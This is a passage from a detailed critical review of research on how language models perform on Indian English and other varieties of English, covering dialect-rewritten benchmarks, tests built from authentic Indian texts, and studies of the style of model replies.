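Rule-based rewriting is rigid, so later projects used language models instead. The most elaborate is *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 first writes a guideline for each eWAVE feature, with questions for deciding whether the feature can apply to a sentence and instructions for applying it. Gemma 2 27B then works through the features that eWAVE rates A for the target variety, in random order. After each change, Llama 3.3 70B compares the new sentence with the original, and the change is kept only if the meaning is the same.

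Lee and colleagues rewrote six benchmarks this way and tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, both from 2025. Across 18 regional dialects, scores fell by an average of 1.3 points on knowledge benchmarks and 4.7 points on reasoning benchmarks. They conclude that reasoning tasks are more sensitive to variation in English.

None of the 18 dialects is Indian English. Lee and colleagues grouped eWAVE's varieties by their features and kept the groups that contained famous dialects, such as African American and Welsh English. The 18 include the English of Tristan da Cunha, a South Atlantic island with a few hundred inhabitants. A second set of tests imitates learners from ten first-language backgrounds, from Arabic to Turkish, but none of the ten is an Indian language. Models lose far more on these tests, 10.9 points on knowledge and 22.6 on reasoning. It would be a mistake to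 apply these figures to Indian English, because rules that copy the errors of beginners from Turkey or Japan do not describe it, even if Quirk might have called it a learner's English.

Trans-EnV is still worth a close look, partly for its method and partly because the headline about reasoning does not survive a breakdown by benchmark:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average loss on dialects, in points |
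|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 1.6 |
| ARC | Knowledge (school science) | 0.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Knowledge (common misconceptions) | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning (word problems) | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | Reasoning (choosing a plausible ending) | 0.5 |
| WinoGrande | Reasoning (who or what a blank refers to) | 10.9 |

Without WinoGrande, the average loss on reasoning is 1.3 points, the same as on knowledge. That average includes an odd HellaSwag result, in which o4-mini scored 6.6 points higher on the dialect versions, and leaving it out too raises the average loss to 2.0 points. How to interpret the larger loss on reasoning therefore depends mostly on why WinoGrande scores fell so much.

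### Damaged questions

A WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In an invented example, "Anna paid for Beth because _ had left her purse at home", the answer is Beth, but that depends on a few small words. Without *for*, Anna is paying Beth, and neither name makes much sense in the blank. Most questions about history or chemistry could still be answered without such a word.

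Several things suggest that the rewriting damaged a good number of these items.

The first is the meaning check, which had a precision of 83.6 percent when people judged a sample of its decisions, so roughly one in six of the changes it let through had altered the meaning. The average WinoGrande item went through about three changes. The checking model was also told to disregard grammar and missing prepositions, which is reasonable for most text but can hide changes in meaning in sentences like Anna's. However, human judges found that 23 of 25 rewrites by Gemma kept their meaning, so the true rate of damage may be lower.

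All seven models lost between 12 and 15 percent of their correct WinoGrande answers on the dialect versions, whether they started at 70.5, like GPT-4o mini, or at 91.1, like Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the dialects were hard to understand, the better models should have lost a smaller share. We would expect similar losses across models if about one item in eight had become impossible to answer.

The learner versions are worse. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Every WinoGrande score in learner English is below that, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 44. Misunderstanding alone cannot easily explain a result below chance. However, the prompt allowed models to answer "none of the above", and they may well have done so when both options were bad. The results on GSM8K's word problems also suggest that misunderstanding is not the whole explanation. The seven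 models scored between 91.1 and 96.4 in SAE. In beginner English, all but GPT-4o mini averaged between 74.9 and 76.7, and in intermediate English the same six averaged between 78.4 and 79.8, as if they had hit a common ceiling each time. One rewritten problem that Lee and colleagues give as an example contains the words "Joe has twice many car Robert".

None of this proves that the items are broken. Dialects differ in their pronouns and small function words, so a real effect could also be largest on WinoGrande. Testing the rewritten items on people who speak the variety would show whether the items are broken. Lee and colleagues used three annotators with strong academic English, who checked whether the model had followed the guidelines and kept the meaning. Those checks are weak evidence of whether a reader from Newfoundland could still fill in the blank.

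### Distance from SAE

Lee and colleagues also measured how far each dialect is from American English. They turned each dialect's eWAVE marks into a list of 235 numbers (1 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 otherwise), compressed the list, and calculated its distance from the list for colloquial American English. Model performance dropped more on the more distant dialects. This pattern appears on all the benchmarks but is stronger on some.

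This result seems to support the prediction that the gap grows with distance from SAE, but errors introduced by the rewriting could also produce it. The two explanations are hard to separate because a more distant dialect has more features marked A, so the rewriting model makes more changes, and each change is another chance to spoil the question. WinoGrande items in the dialect of southeast England received 0.3 changes on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.1 points on them. Newfoundland items received 7.6 changes, and the model lost 22.8 points.

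The older CoQA results suggest that a variety's distance from American English explains at most part of BERT's loss in score, and which features the variety has seems to matter more than how many. By Ziems and colleagues' own measure, Indian, Singapore and urban African American English are all about equally far from colloquial American English, twice as far as Chicano English. Yet BERT lost 15.7 points on Singapore English, compared with 6.4 on Indian English and 6.0 on African American English. Ziems and colleagues suspect that two features account for the larger loss on Singapore English, missing prepositions and the use of *one* to mark relative clauses, as in "The cake John buy one always very nice to eat."

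### EnDive and its filter

For EnDive, Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions from twelve benchmarks in five varieties of English, including Indian English, giving it three example sentences for each variety. Native speakers rated a sample of the rewrites for faithfulness, fluency and formality on a seven-point scale. Indian English scored highest of the five on all three, at 6.45, 6.62 and 6.59.

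GPT-4o's rewrites are certainly easier to read than those of Multi-VALUE. In the soda problem, Peter now buys a cold drink that costs 25 paise an ounce. The sentence is natural, but only its vocabulary and currency have changed, and its grammar is still acceptable in American English. The model now has to know that a rupee has 100 paise, whereas the original didn't require knowing how many cents are in a dollar. Such prices are also long out of date in India. Elsewhere GPT-4o changed the grammar too much and wrote "No fish are being plants." Its high fluency ratings may partly reflect how often it left sentences unchanged.

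Many of the Indian English rewrites barely differed from the originals. Gupta and colleagues wanted a hard test, so they compared each rewrite with its original using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences from 0 to 1, and discarded those that scored 0.7 or more. On the GSM8K word problems, this removed 56.5 percent of the Indian English rewrites and 0.1 percent of the Jamaican ones. Across the twelve benchmarks, the filter removed between 15.6 and 84.8 percent of the Indian English items. The highest figure is for HumanEval, where only about 25 of 164 programming tasks remained, so each task counts for about 4 percentage points of a model's score.

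The filter makes the test harder and less representative. The questions that GPT-4o changed only lightly may well resemble what educated Indians write. If so, the filter discarded the typical questions and kept the unusual ones. GPT-4o scored 2.8 points lower on the Indian English version of BoolQ, which kept about 400 of 1,000 questions. If it would have lost nothing on the other 600, its gap on the whole set would be only about 1.1 points.

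The table gives the gap in points on six of the benchmarks when the prompt told the models to work step by step. A negative number means the model did better in Indian English. The scores cover five models and come from the first version of Gupta and colleagues' study, from April 2025. The version published that November covers seven models.

| Benchmark | Items left (approx.) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 8B |
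|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 420 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no) | 400 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 375 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| FOLIO (formal logic) | 300 | 5.2 | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 435 | 2.6 | −2.5 | 23.6 | 3.2 | −19.2 |
| WSC (pronoun reference) | 510 | 18.8 | 29.9 | 25.3 | 34.6 | 4.9 |

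The SAE and Indian English scores are not properly paired. Llama's SAE score is identical for all five varieties, although the filter left a different set of questions for each, so the SAE score must cover questions that the Indian English score does not. The filtered questions could be longer or harder to begin with.

The GSM8K results look wrong. Llama gained 19 points from Indian English, while Claude lost 24. Working step by step made almost no difference to Llama's score in SAE (58.4 without, 58.3 with), but raised it from 57.9 to 77.5 in Indian English. Without step-by-step instructions, GPT-4o mini scored 33.3 in Indian English and 89.0 in SAE, but with them it scored slightly higher in Indian English. Wording changes such as "cold drink" and "paise" could not plausibly produce this pattern. More likely, the SAE and Indian English runs differed in some setting, perhaps in how much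 room the model had to reason.

Scores also fell sharply on WSC, a small, older relative of WinoGrande, with a different rewriting method and different models. Four of the five models dropped by 19 to 35 points, and most ended up near the 50 percent expected from guessing. Models may lose track of pronouns in nonstandard English, but the rewriting may also have damaged the test items. A model that smooths a sentence can easily drop the tested pronoun or replace it with a name, so that the answer key refers to a word that is no longer there. Pronoun tests should stay out of any average until someone checks these items by hand.

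That leaves COPA, BoolQ and MultiRC as the most believable results, with gaps of 0 to about 5 points on questions selected for being unusual. With 400 items, chance alone can move a score by almost 3 points either way. Multi-VALUE, which changes grammar much more heavily and adds no Indian vocabulary, produced gaps of 2 to 4 points on BoolQ. The two methods fail in different ways, so their rough agreement on BoolQ is some evidence that the gap there is real.

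### Newer models

The strongest models with Indian English scores in these studies are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. Research from 2026 has mostly studied other questions. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, on identifying varieties of English and writing in them. Opus 4.1 was right about 70 percent of the time on the combined score, and the small model Qwen3 8B about 33 percent. Many people understand Canadians but take them for Americans, so failing to identify a variety of English does not imply failing to understand it. This weakens the argument in *DialectLLM* that a model cannot reliably understand users if it cannot tell whether they speak Canadian, Nigerian or Philippine English.

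India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published *Inspect India Evals* (2026) in July, partly because it considers MMLU and similar tests too Western. Its six benchmarks include MMLU in sixteen Indian languages and tests of social bias, safety and cultural knowledge, but none is a rewrite into Indian English. *DiaLLM*, also from July, aims to adapt models to several varieties of English, including Indian English, but uses a benchmark rewritten in African American English. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), from August, briefly reviews the English dialect benchmarks, and the latest it lists are from 2025.

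Running the old tests on a current model would take little work, because Ziems and colleagues released their code and the CoQA questions that Indian speakers had corrected. Those 5,289 questions are the only large rewritten set described here in which speakers checked the Indian English question by question. A current model might well show no gap on them, but the questions never use the word *lakh*.

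## Tests on English written or spoken by Indians

Researchers can collect reviews, comments and messages that Indians have written in English instead of rewriting a benchmark. Most tests built from such texts are unpaired, meaning the Indian texts have no matching versions in another variety, so raw score gaps combine the effect of the variety with other differences between the countries.

### What speakers complain about

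*Perceptions of Language Technology Failures from South Asian English Speakers* (Holt, Held and Yang, 2024) surveyed 78 US residents who speak South Asian English, a group of varieties that includes Indian English, and 97 who speak Standard American English. Most people in both groups could remember technology failing to understand them, but the South Asian English speakers did so 14 percent more often. They were also more likely to name a written tool, such as ChatGPT, a search engine or Grammarly, and less likely to name a spoken one, such as Siri.

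The most common complaint, from 43 percent, was that software did not understand individual words. Another 20 percent mentioned colloquial language, and 18 percent mentioned switching between languages. This fits the prediction that vocabulary causes more trouble than grammar, but people may notice an unknown word more easily than a misread sentence. Some of the words may not be South Asian. One participant avoids saying *buggy* for a shopping cart, a usage from the American South.

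Many South Asian speakers said they change their words and grammar to make technology work better. If so, their messages to a chatbot contain fewer features of their variety of English than their messages to friends, and a benchmark built from chat logs would miss the features they avoid. Users in India may adapt less than these participants, who deal with Americans every day.

### Tests of vocabulary and syntax

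Holt, Held and Yang then turned the complaints into two tests and ran them on eight families of open models and on models from three companies.

The vocabulary test has 724 dialect terms and 317 loanwords from South Asian languages. For each one, the model chooses among four definitions: the correct one from Wiktionary and three that belong to other terms. Fifteen open models got more than 60 percent of a control set right, and 14 of them did significantly worse on the South Asian words. Four of the six commercial models also did significantly worse on these words. The other two, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, scored above 90 percent. Most models found the loanwords harder than the dialect terms.

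The strongest models of 2024 had thus nearly closed the gap on dictionary knowledge, but they might still misread the words in an email. If *revert* came with the choices "to reply", a kind of bread, a garment and a relative by marriage, a model that knew only the American meaning would still pick "to reply" by elimination. Because the wrong definitions are random, they rarely include the one that would mislead a reader, in this case "to change back".

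The syntax test has 110 sentences, each with a construction that linguists have recorded in Indian English. Each is paired with a sentence whose construction they have not recorded there, and the model passes if it assigns the Indian sentence a higher probability. An invented example is "He is owning two cars" and "He done own two cars". Every model was close to perfect on the American version of the test and significantly worse on the Indian one, where the best score was 89 percent, from LLaMA 65B. Holt and colleagues found the same shortfall in small and large models and concluded that scaling alone was unlikely to remove it.

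The syntax results concern which sentences a model expects. A model can find a sentence unexpected, or fail to name its variety of English, and still understand it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many questions a model would get wrong.

In a newer test of slang, however, models did better on the Indian items than on the Australian ones. Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *Far Out*, removed a slang expression from a passage and asked seven models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, to restore it. The models almost never succeeded without options. Given four options, they chose correctly 54 percent of the time for Indian slang and 44 percent for Australian. But the Indian reviewer had thrown out 93 percent of the candidate expressions, leaving only 64, compared with 313 for Australia. Some of the remaining Indian expressions, such as *prepone*, are also easy to work out.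 The two sets may therefore differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the country.

### Reviews and Reddit comments

For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected English Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and Britain and paid native speakers to label them for sentiment (positive or negative) and sarcasm.

The researchers assigned each text to a variety of English by its origin, using the city for reviews and the forum for Reddit comments. The Indian reviews cover places in cities of more than 100,000 people, and the thresholds for the other two countries were lower. The researchers left out tourist attractions because foreigners write many of those reviews. The Indian comments come from two general forums and one for Bollywood gossip, while the Australian ones come partly from a politics forum and the British ones partly from a meme forum.

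Where a text comes from is an imperfect guide to the variety of English it uses. When an Indian and a British annotator guessed the origin of 300 of the texts, their guesses agreed only weakly with the true origin (Cohen's kappa of 0.41 and 0.34) and even less with each other (0.26). They had more trouble telling Australian from British texts than recognizing Indian ones. In an earlier round of the project, one annotator recognized 88 percent of the Indian reviews as Indian and the other 64 percent. Reviews that a careful reader cannot identify as Indian probably contain few features of Indian English, so a model's errors on them probably have another cause.

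Srirag and colleagues trained nine models on the labeled texts and scored them with the macro F-score, which treats both labels as equally important even if one is rare. For each label,

F = 100 × 2 × (correct uses of the label) / (uses of the label by the model + texts that truly have it)

and the macro F-score is the average over the two labels. These are the averages over the nine models:

| Task | Australia | Britain | India |
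|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 94 | 86 | 64 |
| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 78 | 78 | 69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 62 | 58 | 56 |

India comes last on every row, by as much as 30 points. The scores for each model, averaged over the three countries, help to explain the largest gap:

| Model | Sentiment, reviews | Sentiment, Reddit | Sarcasm, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 91 | 84 | 68 |
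| RoBERTa | 89 | 79 | 55 |
| ALBERT | 88 | 75 | 65 |
| BERT | 88 | 80 | 60 |
| Multilingual BERT | 88 | 65 | 68 |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 86 | 78 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79 | 60 | 45 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 77 | 73 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45 | 82 | 52 |

Qwen, the largest of the nine, is the second-best model on Reddit sentiment and by far the worst on reviews. It can hardly have failed in Australia, because the other eight models would then have needed perfect scores to reach an average of 94. If it scored about 94 there, its Indian and British scores must average

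(3 × 45 − 94) / 2 ≈ 20

A model that called every review negative would also score 20, since three-quarters of the reviews in both countries are positive. Qwen's low scores for Britain and India therefore probably come from a problem in its training or in the way the researchers read its answers, rather than from misreading Indian reviews. Without Qwen, the British average rises to about 94, level with Australia's, and the Indian average to about 70.

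The same arithmetic suggests that XLM-RoBERTa scored about 43 on Indian reviews, the score a model gets by calling every review positive, and that Gemma scored about 49. The remaining six models would average about 77 in India, 17 points below Australia. These estimates come from rounded averages and assume that each model did about equally well in Australia and Britain. A 17-point gap is still large, but three models that barely learned the task seem to account for nearly half of the published 30-point gap.

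### Star ratings, length and sarcasm rates

Even 17 points could have causes other than Indian English. To make the task harder, the researchers kept only reviews with two or four stars. Their earlier paper, Srirag, Painter and colleagues (2024), *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English*, shows how much such choices matter. It used the stars themselves as labels and added reviews from New York. The scores are averages over three small models:

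| Reviews from | 1 or 5 stars | 2 or 4 stars | 2 or 4 stars, shortest quarter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 93.5 | 86.5 | 86.3 |
| Australia | 97.2 | 81.8 | 87.3 |
| Britain | 96.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| India | 95.0 | 75.6 | 82.0 |

The models did slightly better on Indian reviews than on New York ones when the ratings were extreme. When the ratings were moderate, they did 10.9 points worse on the Indian reviews, and removing the shortest reviews reduced the gap to 4.3. The Indian reviews were in Indian English in all three comparisons. One reason for the larger gap may be that four-star and two-star reviews read more alike in India than in New York. Another is that only 15 percent of the moderate Indian reviews had two stars, against 32 percent in New York, and a high macro F-score is harder to reach when one label is rare.

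A rare label can explain the entire sarcasm gap. In the Reddit data, 42 percent of Australian comments are sarcastic, 22 percent of British ones and 13 percent of Indian ones. Imagine a model that handles all three varieties equally well: everywhere, it detects 60 percent of the sarcastic comments and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others. Its scores would still differ by country:

| Country | Sarcastic comments | Score of the imaginary model | Average of the nine real models |
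|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 42% | 70 | 62 |
| Britain | 22% | 68 | 58 |
| India | 13% | 63 | 56 |

The imaginary model loses 7 points between Australia and India, and the real ones lost 6.

Rare labels do not explain the 9-point gap in Reddit sentiment. British comments are the most lopsided, at only 12 percent positive, yet the models did as well on them as on Australian ones. Disagreement about the labels is not an obvious cause either. When a second annotator relabeled 50 texts from each country, agreement on sentiment was slightly higher for India (0.65) than for Australia (0.61). The gap could come from length, since Indian comments average 27 words and Australian ones 52. Some Indian comments also mix in other languages. Even so, Reddit sentiment is BESSTIE's most credible evidence that models have more trouble with Indian comments.

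Misclassified texts might show whether Indian English causes the errors. Srirag and colleagues counted 97 dialect features in 90 Indian texts that Mistral misclassified, compared with 9 in 70 Australian texts. But they did not count the features in texts that Mistral classified correctly. If those texts also average about one feature each, the count is no evidence that the features caused the errors.

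### Training on one country and testing on another

Srirag and colleagues tested whether training Mistral on Indian texts helps with Indian texts more than training on Australian ones does, as it should if Indian English is the obstacle. Its sentiment scores stayed fairly stable whichever country's texts they trained it on, which suggests that the Indian examples provided little information about language that the others could not.

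Training a model to detect sarcasm in comments from one country raised its score for that country and lowered it for others. The researchers conclude that detecting sarcasm requires knowledge of the local culture. That is plausible, but the different rates of sarcasm offer a simpler explanation. Two in five of the Australian forum comments are sarcastic, compared with about one in eight of the Indian comments, so a model trained on the Australian comments will label too many Indian comments sarcastic. Training sets with equal shares of sarcastic comments would show which explanation is right.

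A follow-up looked at why models miss Indian sarcasm. Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025), in *Nek Minit*, took 150 sarcastic texts from each of three sources: BESSTIE's Australian comments, its Indian comments, and FLUTE, an existing American dataset. They asked two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.2 3B, to say whether each text was sarcastic and to explain why. The models could also answer that they needed more context. Gemma's accuracy depended heavily on what help it got:

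| What Gemma received | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 97% | 70% | 59% |
| The text and its country | not tested | 72% | 61% |
| The text and a search tool | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| The text and a five-step method for working out intent | 100% | 94% | 91% |

Given only the text, Gemma responded with a request for more context on 43 of the 150 Indian texts and 9 of the Australian ones. With a search tool, it did so on only 4 of the Indian texts. It probably lacked information about the people and events that the comments mocked, which the rule in the first section counts as knowledge of India, not as difficulty with Indian English. The comments also average 14 words and appear without the surrounding discussion, so an Indian reader might have asked for context too.

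The success of the five-step method is harder to interpret because every text in the test was sarcastic, so a model that called everything sarcastic would score 100 percent. But the method also raised the average rating GPT-4o gave Gemma's explanations of the Indian texts, from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5.

### A word-guessing game

Games played in pairs allow a better comparison because researchers can give everyone the same task. In the game of taboo, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other tries to guess it. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues released MD3, a set of transcribed games between speakers of the same variety of English, including American and Indian English. Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2024) turned these games into a test in *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*. They kept only the games in which the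 guesser found the word, cut each transcript off just before the correct guess, and asked a model to supply the missing word. The model could answer anything in one version of the test and had to choose from a list of all the words in the dataset in the other.

Because of the filter, a human listener guessed the word in every conversation, a check that few other tests have. So if a model can guess the word from an American conversation but not from an Indian one, the reason is not simply that the Indian describer was unclear.

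The two groups did not play under equal conditions, though, because MD3's words lean toward Western people and things, which the Indian players knew less well. Indian games averaged 6.8 turns, compared with 4.1 for American games. In one game, an Indian describer explained *idli*, a breakfast food, to lead the guesser to the similar-sounding *Adele*. To follow this, a model needs to know South Indian food and notice that the two words sound alike, and neither has much to do with Indian English grammar.

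To find out how much of the gap was due to the variety of English, Srirag and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite the Indian transcripts in neutral English. In the table, "variety" is the part of the gap that disappeared after the rewriting, and "other causes" is the part that remained.

| Model | Task | American | Indian | Indian, rewritten | Total gap | Other causes | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
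| GPT-4 | Free answer | 67.8 | 45.6 | 45.8 | 22.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Free answer | 52.7 | 34.4 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Free answer | 60.5 | 43.8 | 45.8 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | Choice from list | 78.8 | 72.5 | 77.1 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Choice from list | 50.8 | 47.5 | 57.3 | 3.3 | −6.5 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Choice from list | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 3.4 |

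On average, the models scored 12.9 points lower on the Indian games, and using GPT-4 to remove the Indian English narrowed the gap by only 4.2 points. The rest presumably reflects the unfamiliar words and the way people played. GPT-4's errors support this explanation. Among 30 misjudged games from each country, the describer broke the answer into parts (explaining *Billie* and then *Holiday*, for example) in 16 of the Indian games and 3 of the American ones. Players may do that when they don't recognize the name on the card.

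The split is uncertain for two reasons. GPT-4 sometimes produced a summary instead of a rewritten conversation, and the researchers dropped those games, leaving 131 of the original 160. For GPT-4's free answers, the effect of the variety could be anywhere from about −10 to +12 points, depending on how many of the 29 dropped games it had answered correctly. The researchers also told GPT-4 to remove "all exaggerations", and the rewritten games average 43 words instead of 57. Some of the lost words may have been clues, in which case the table understates how much the variety matters.

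Transcription could have the opposite effect. The human guesser heard the describer, but the models read a transcript, with fragments such as "beside your. uh. what is your elder?" If transcribers made more mistakes with Indian accents, the models did worse on Indian games partly because they received poorer text. A rewrite that corrected those mistakes would then make the variety look more important than it is.

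Srirag and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, using Multi-VALUE to add Indian English grammar to the American games. This lowered scores by an average of 9.9 points, more than twice the gain from removing real Indian English. The two sets of games differ, but the result fits the evidence in the previous section that Multi-VALUE uses Indian English features much more often than Indians do.

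### Training a model to close the gap

Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein (2025), in *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter*, tried to close the gap by training adapters for two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior while leaving the original weights alone. Their dialect adapter learned from pairs of American and Indian games. When both games had the same answer, training pulled the model's internal representation of the Indian game toward that of the American one, and when the answers differed, it pushed the two apart. A second adapter then learned to guess the word.

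| Training | Accuracy on Indian games |
|---|---|
| 31 Indian games | 27.2 |
| 62 American games | 30.3 |
| Both sets of games | 32.2 |
| Both sets of games, with the dialect adapter | 35.7 |

These are averages over the two models. Models trained on American games scored 44.8 on the American test, so the gap fell from 17.6 points to 9.1. The paper reports these gaps as 64.7 and 25 percent because it divides them by the Indian scores.

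Most of the improvement came from training on more games, and American games helped with the Indian test more than Indian ones did, perhaps because there were twice as many. The dialect adapter added 3.5 points, or about six of the 160 test games per model. It had little to learn from, since only 11 of its 144 training pairs had the same answer. The results suggest that the models needed training on the game at least as much as exposure to Indian English.

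The researchers also looked for Indian English features in the games that the adapted models still got wrong. The most common was an extra article, as in "It's a one word". eWAVE rates the extra *a* as absent from Indian English, so a test that followed the atlas strictly would leave out the feature these players used most in the failed games. The researchers again did not count how often it occurred in the games the models got right.

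### The size of the gap compared with rewritten benchmarks

Raw gaps on authentic material are mostly larger than those on rewritten benchmarks. GPT-4 lost 22 points on Indian word games, while GPT-4o lost about 3 on BoolQ questions it had rewritten itself. The gaps are much closer once other differences between the countries are removed. About 4 points of the word-game gap then remain for the variety of English, and the most believable results on rewritten questions ranged from 0 to about 5.

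The two kinds of test have different weaknesses, so their similar figures are reassuring. But the agreement is based on one set of 131 games and a rewrite that may have removed clues. The tests also cover a narrow range of material. None uses *lakh* or *crore* in a calculation, and hardly any check whether a model understood what the writer wanted.

No one appears to have repeated any of these comparisons on a current frontier model. The newest models in the main BESSTIE comparison date from September 2024, and those in the word-game studies and the survey paper's tests are from 2024 or earlier. *Nek Minit* used Gemma 3, from 2025. *DiaLLM*, from July 2026, has the most recent BESSTIE scores, but its models have at most 8 billion parameters, and it gives their scores before training only for all the countries together, about 86 on sentiment and 37 on sarcasm. *Inspect India Evals*, also from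 July 2026, tested five open models of up to 32 billion parameters and found weaknesses in their knowledge of Indian culture, the kind of knowledge the *idli* clue requires.

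## The quality and variety of the model's replies

An accuracy score measures whether an answer is right, not how the model words it. In an invented example, a user in India writes, "My father expired last month. Kindly tell what all documents bank will be needing to close his account." (*Expired* is an ordinary way to say *died* in India.) One model offers condolences and lists the documents. Another gives the same list but opens with a cheerful greeting, explains what a bank account is and suggests a corrected version of the question. Both would get full marks for accuracy. A courteous reply in American English would too, even if the user had to change the spelling before sending it to an Indian bank.

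### How ChatGPT replied in 2024

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent about 50 messages in each of ten varieties of English to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have replaced. The Indian messages were personal letters from ICE-India. The researchers chose ten features for each variety and counted them in the messages and the replies.

| Variety of the message | Share kept | Features in replies | Features in messages |
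|---|---|---|---|
| American | 78% | 230 | 295 |
| British | 72% | 210 | 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 | 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 | 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| Five others | 2 to 4% | 1 to 2 | 26 to 63 |

The difference between 78 and 16 percent mostly reflects the choice of features. The American list includes the *-s* in "she eats", adverbs in *-ly* and the auxiliary verb *be*, which any standard English reply will contain, while the Indian list includes missing articles and the invariant *isn't it*, which will not appear in such a reply. The counts therefore show only that GPT-3.5 answered nearly everyone in standard English.

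Most of the Indian features that survived in the replies were words. Loanwords appeared in 17 of the letters and 7 of the replies, where the model was often repeating a word such as the respectful title *Shri*. About 20 letters had missing articles, but almost none of the replies did. Distinctively British spelling appeared in 59 percent of the Indian letters and 9 percent of the replies, while American spelling appeared in none of the letters and 36 percent of the replies.

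Fleisig and colleagues then asked native speakers to rate replies to messages in their own variety, from 1 to 5, on nine qualities. Compared with replies to American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties were rated on average 25 percent more demeaning, 19 percent more stereotyping, 15 percent more condescending, and 9 percent worse at showing that the model had understood. Replies to Indian English were rated among the most demeaning and stereotyping, and they were the most formal and the least warm and friendly of all ten varieties.

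These percentages sound larger than they are because the scale starts at 1. If the American and British replies averaged 1.6 for demeaning content, a 25 percent increase would bring the average to 2.0, still close to "not at all". Each group also rated only its own variety, so the model looks worse on a variety whose raters are harsher.

The kinds of message differed as well. The American and British messages were Reddit posts, and the instructions told the model to answer as the recipient, so with the Indian letters it had to play a friend or relative. A stiff reply to a family letter probably seems colder than a stiff reply to a stranger's question. The survey company also did not recruit in India, so the Indian raters lived abroad. A remedy would be to have raters in India judge replies to the same letters in Indian English and in SAE, without knowing which version each reply answers.

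### What happened when the model imitated the sender

A second set of instructions told the models to match the sender's dialect, formality and tone. The table gives the average change in ratings for the eight varieties other than American and British English.

| Comparison | Comprehension | Stereotyping | Formality | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, imitating instead of simply replying | −6% | +10% | −15% | No clear change |
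| GPT-4 imitating instead of GPT-3.5 imitating | +10% | +14% | −18% | +7% |

When told to imitate the writer, GPT-4 showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5 but produced more stereotypes. Its stereotyping ratings were 39 percent higher than GPT-3.5's even when it imitated American and British writers, so the problem was not confined to varieties with little training data. Fleisig and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, which is the comparison a user would most want. Its default replies might have shown the better comprehension without the stereotyping.

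### American English as the default since then

No one appears to have repeated the ratings by Indian speakers with a current model. Later studies have instead measured the language of the replies, and all found that standard English, usually American, remains the default.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests in SAE and in six other varieties, none of them Indian, and compared the replies. Their measure is

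convergence = (features in replies to the variety version − features in replies to the SAE version) / (the same difference between the requests)

where "features" means how often the variety's features occur. A value of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests did, and 0 means that the model writes the same way to everyone. Phrases copied from the request do not count, which removes the kind of repetition that kept *Shri* in ChatGPT's replies. Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.009 for African American English and between 0.089 and 0.207 for British spelling. For Nigerian Pidgin the range was 0.116 to 0.502, so the default is not universal. The spelling result matters most for India, where people learn British spelling at school.

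The researchers also followed ten families of open models through training. OLMo 2 7B, a small model whose developers publish every stage, scored 0.171 on British spelling after learning only to predict text. Its score fell to 0.120 after training on example answers and to 0.058 after preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The final model could still write African American English when asked, using its features at 57 percent of the rate in authentic text, compared with 1 percent by default.

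Asking a model for a particular variety does not always work as well for British English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) had ten models answer questions in about 50 words and used software to label each answer American or British. On encyclopedic questions, the software labeled 79 percent of GPT-4o's answers American, which fell to 45 percent when the prompt asked for British English. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 76 to 42 percent. On a test with news articles, the software mistook roughly one British text in ten for American, an error rate too low to explain those figures. But the software has to choose a label even when a short answer contains nothing distinctively American or British, so some of the answers labeled American may have suited a British reader.

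The pattern is similar in transcribed conversation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini to continue real conversations. Both models used fewer features of African American English than the speakers had, and Gemini used the fewest when it reasoned before answering.

### Weak English in the prompt, weaker replies

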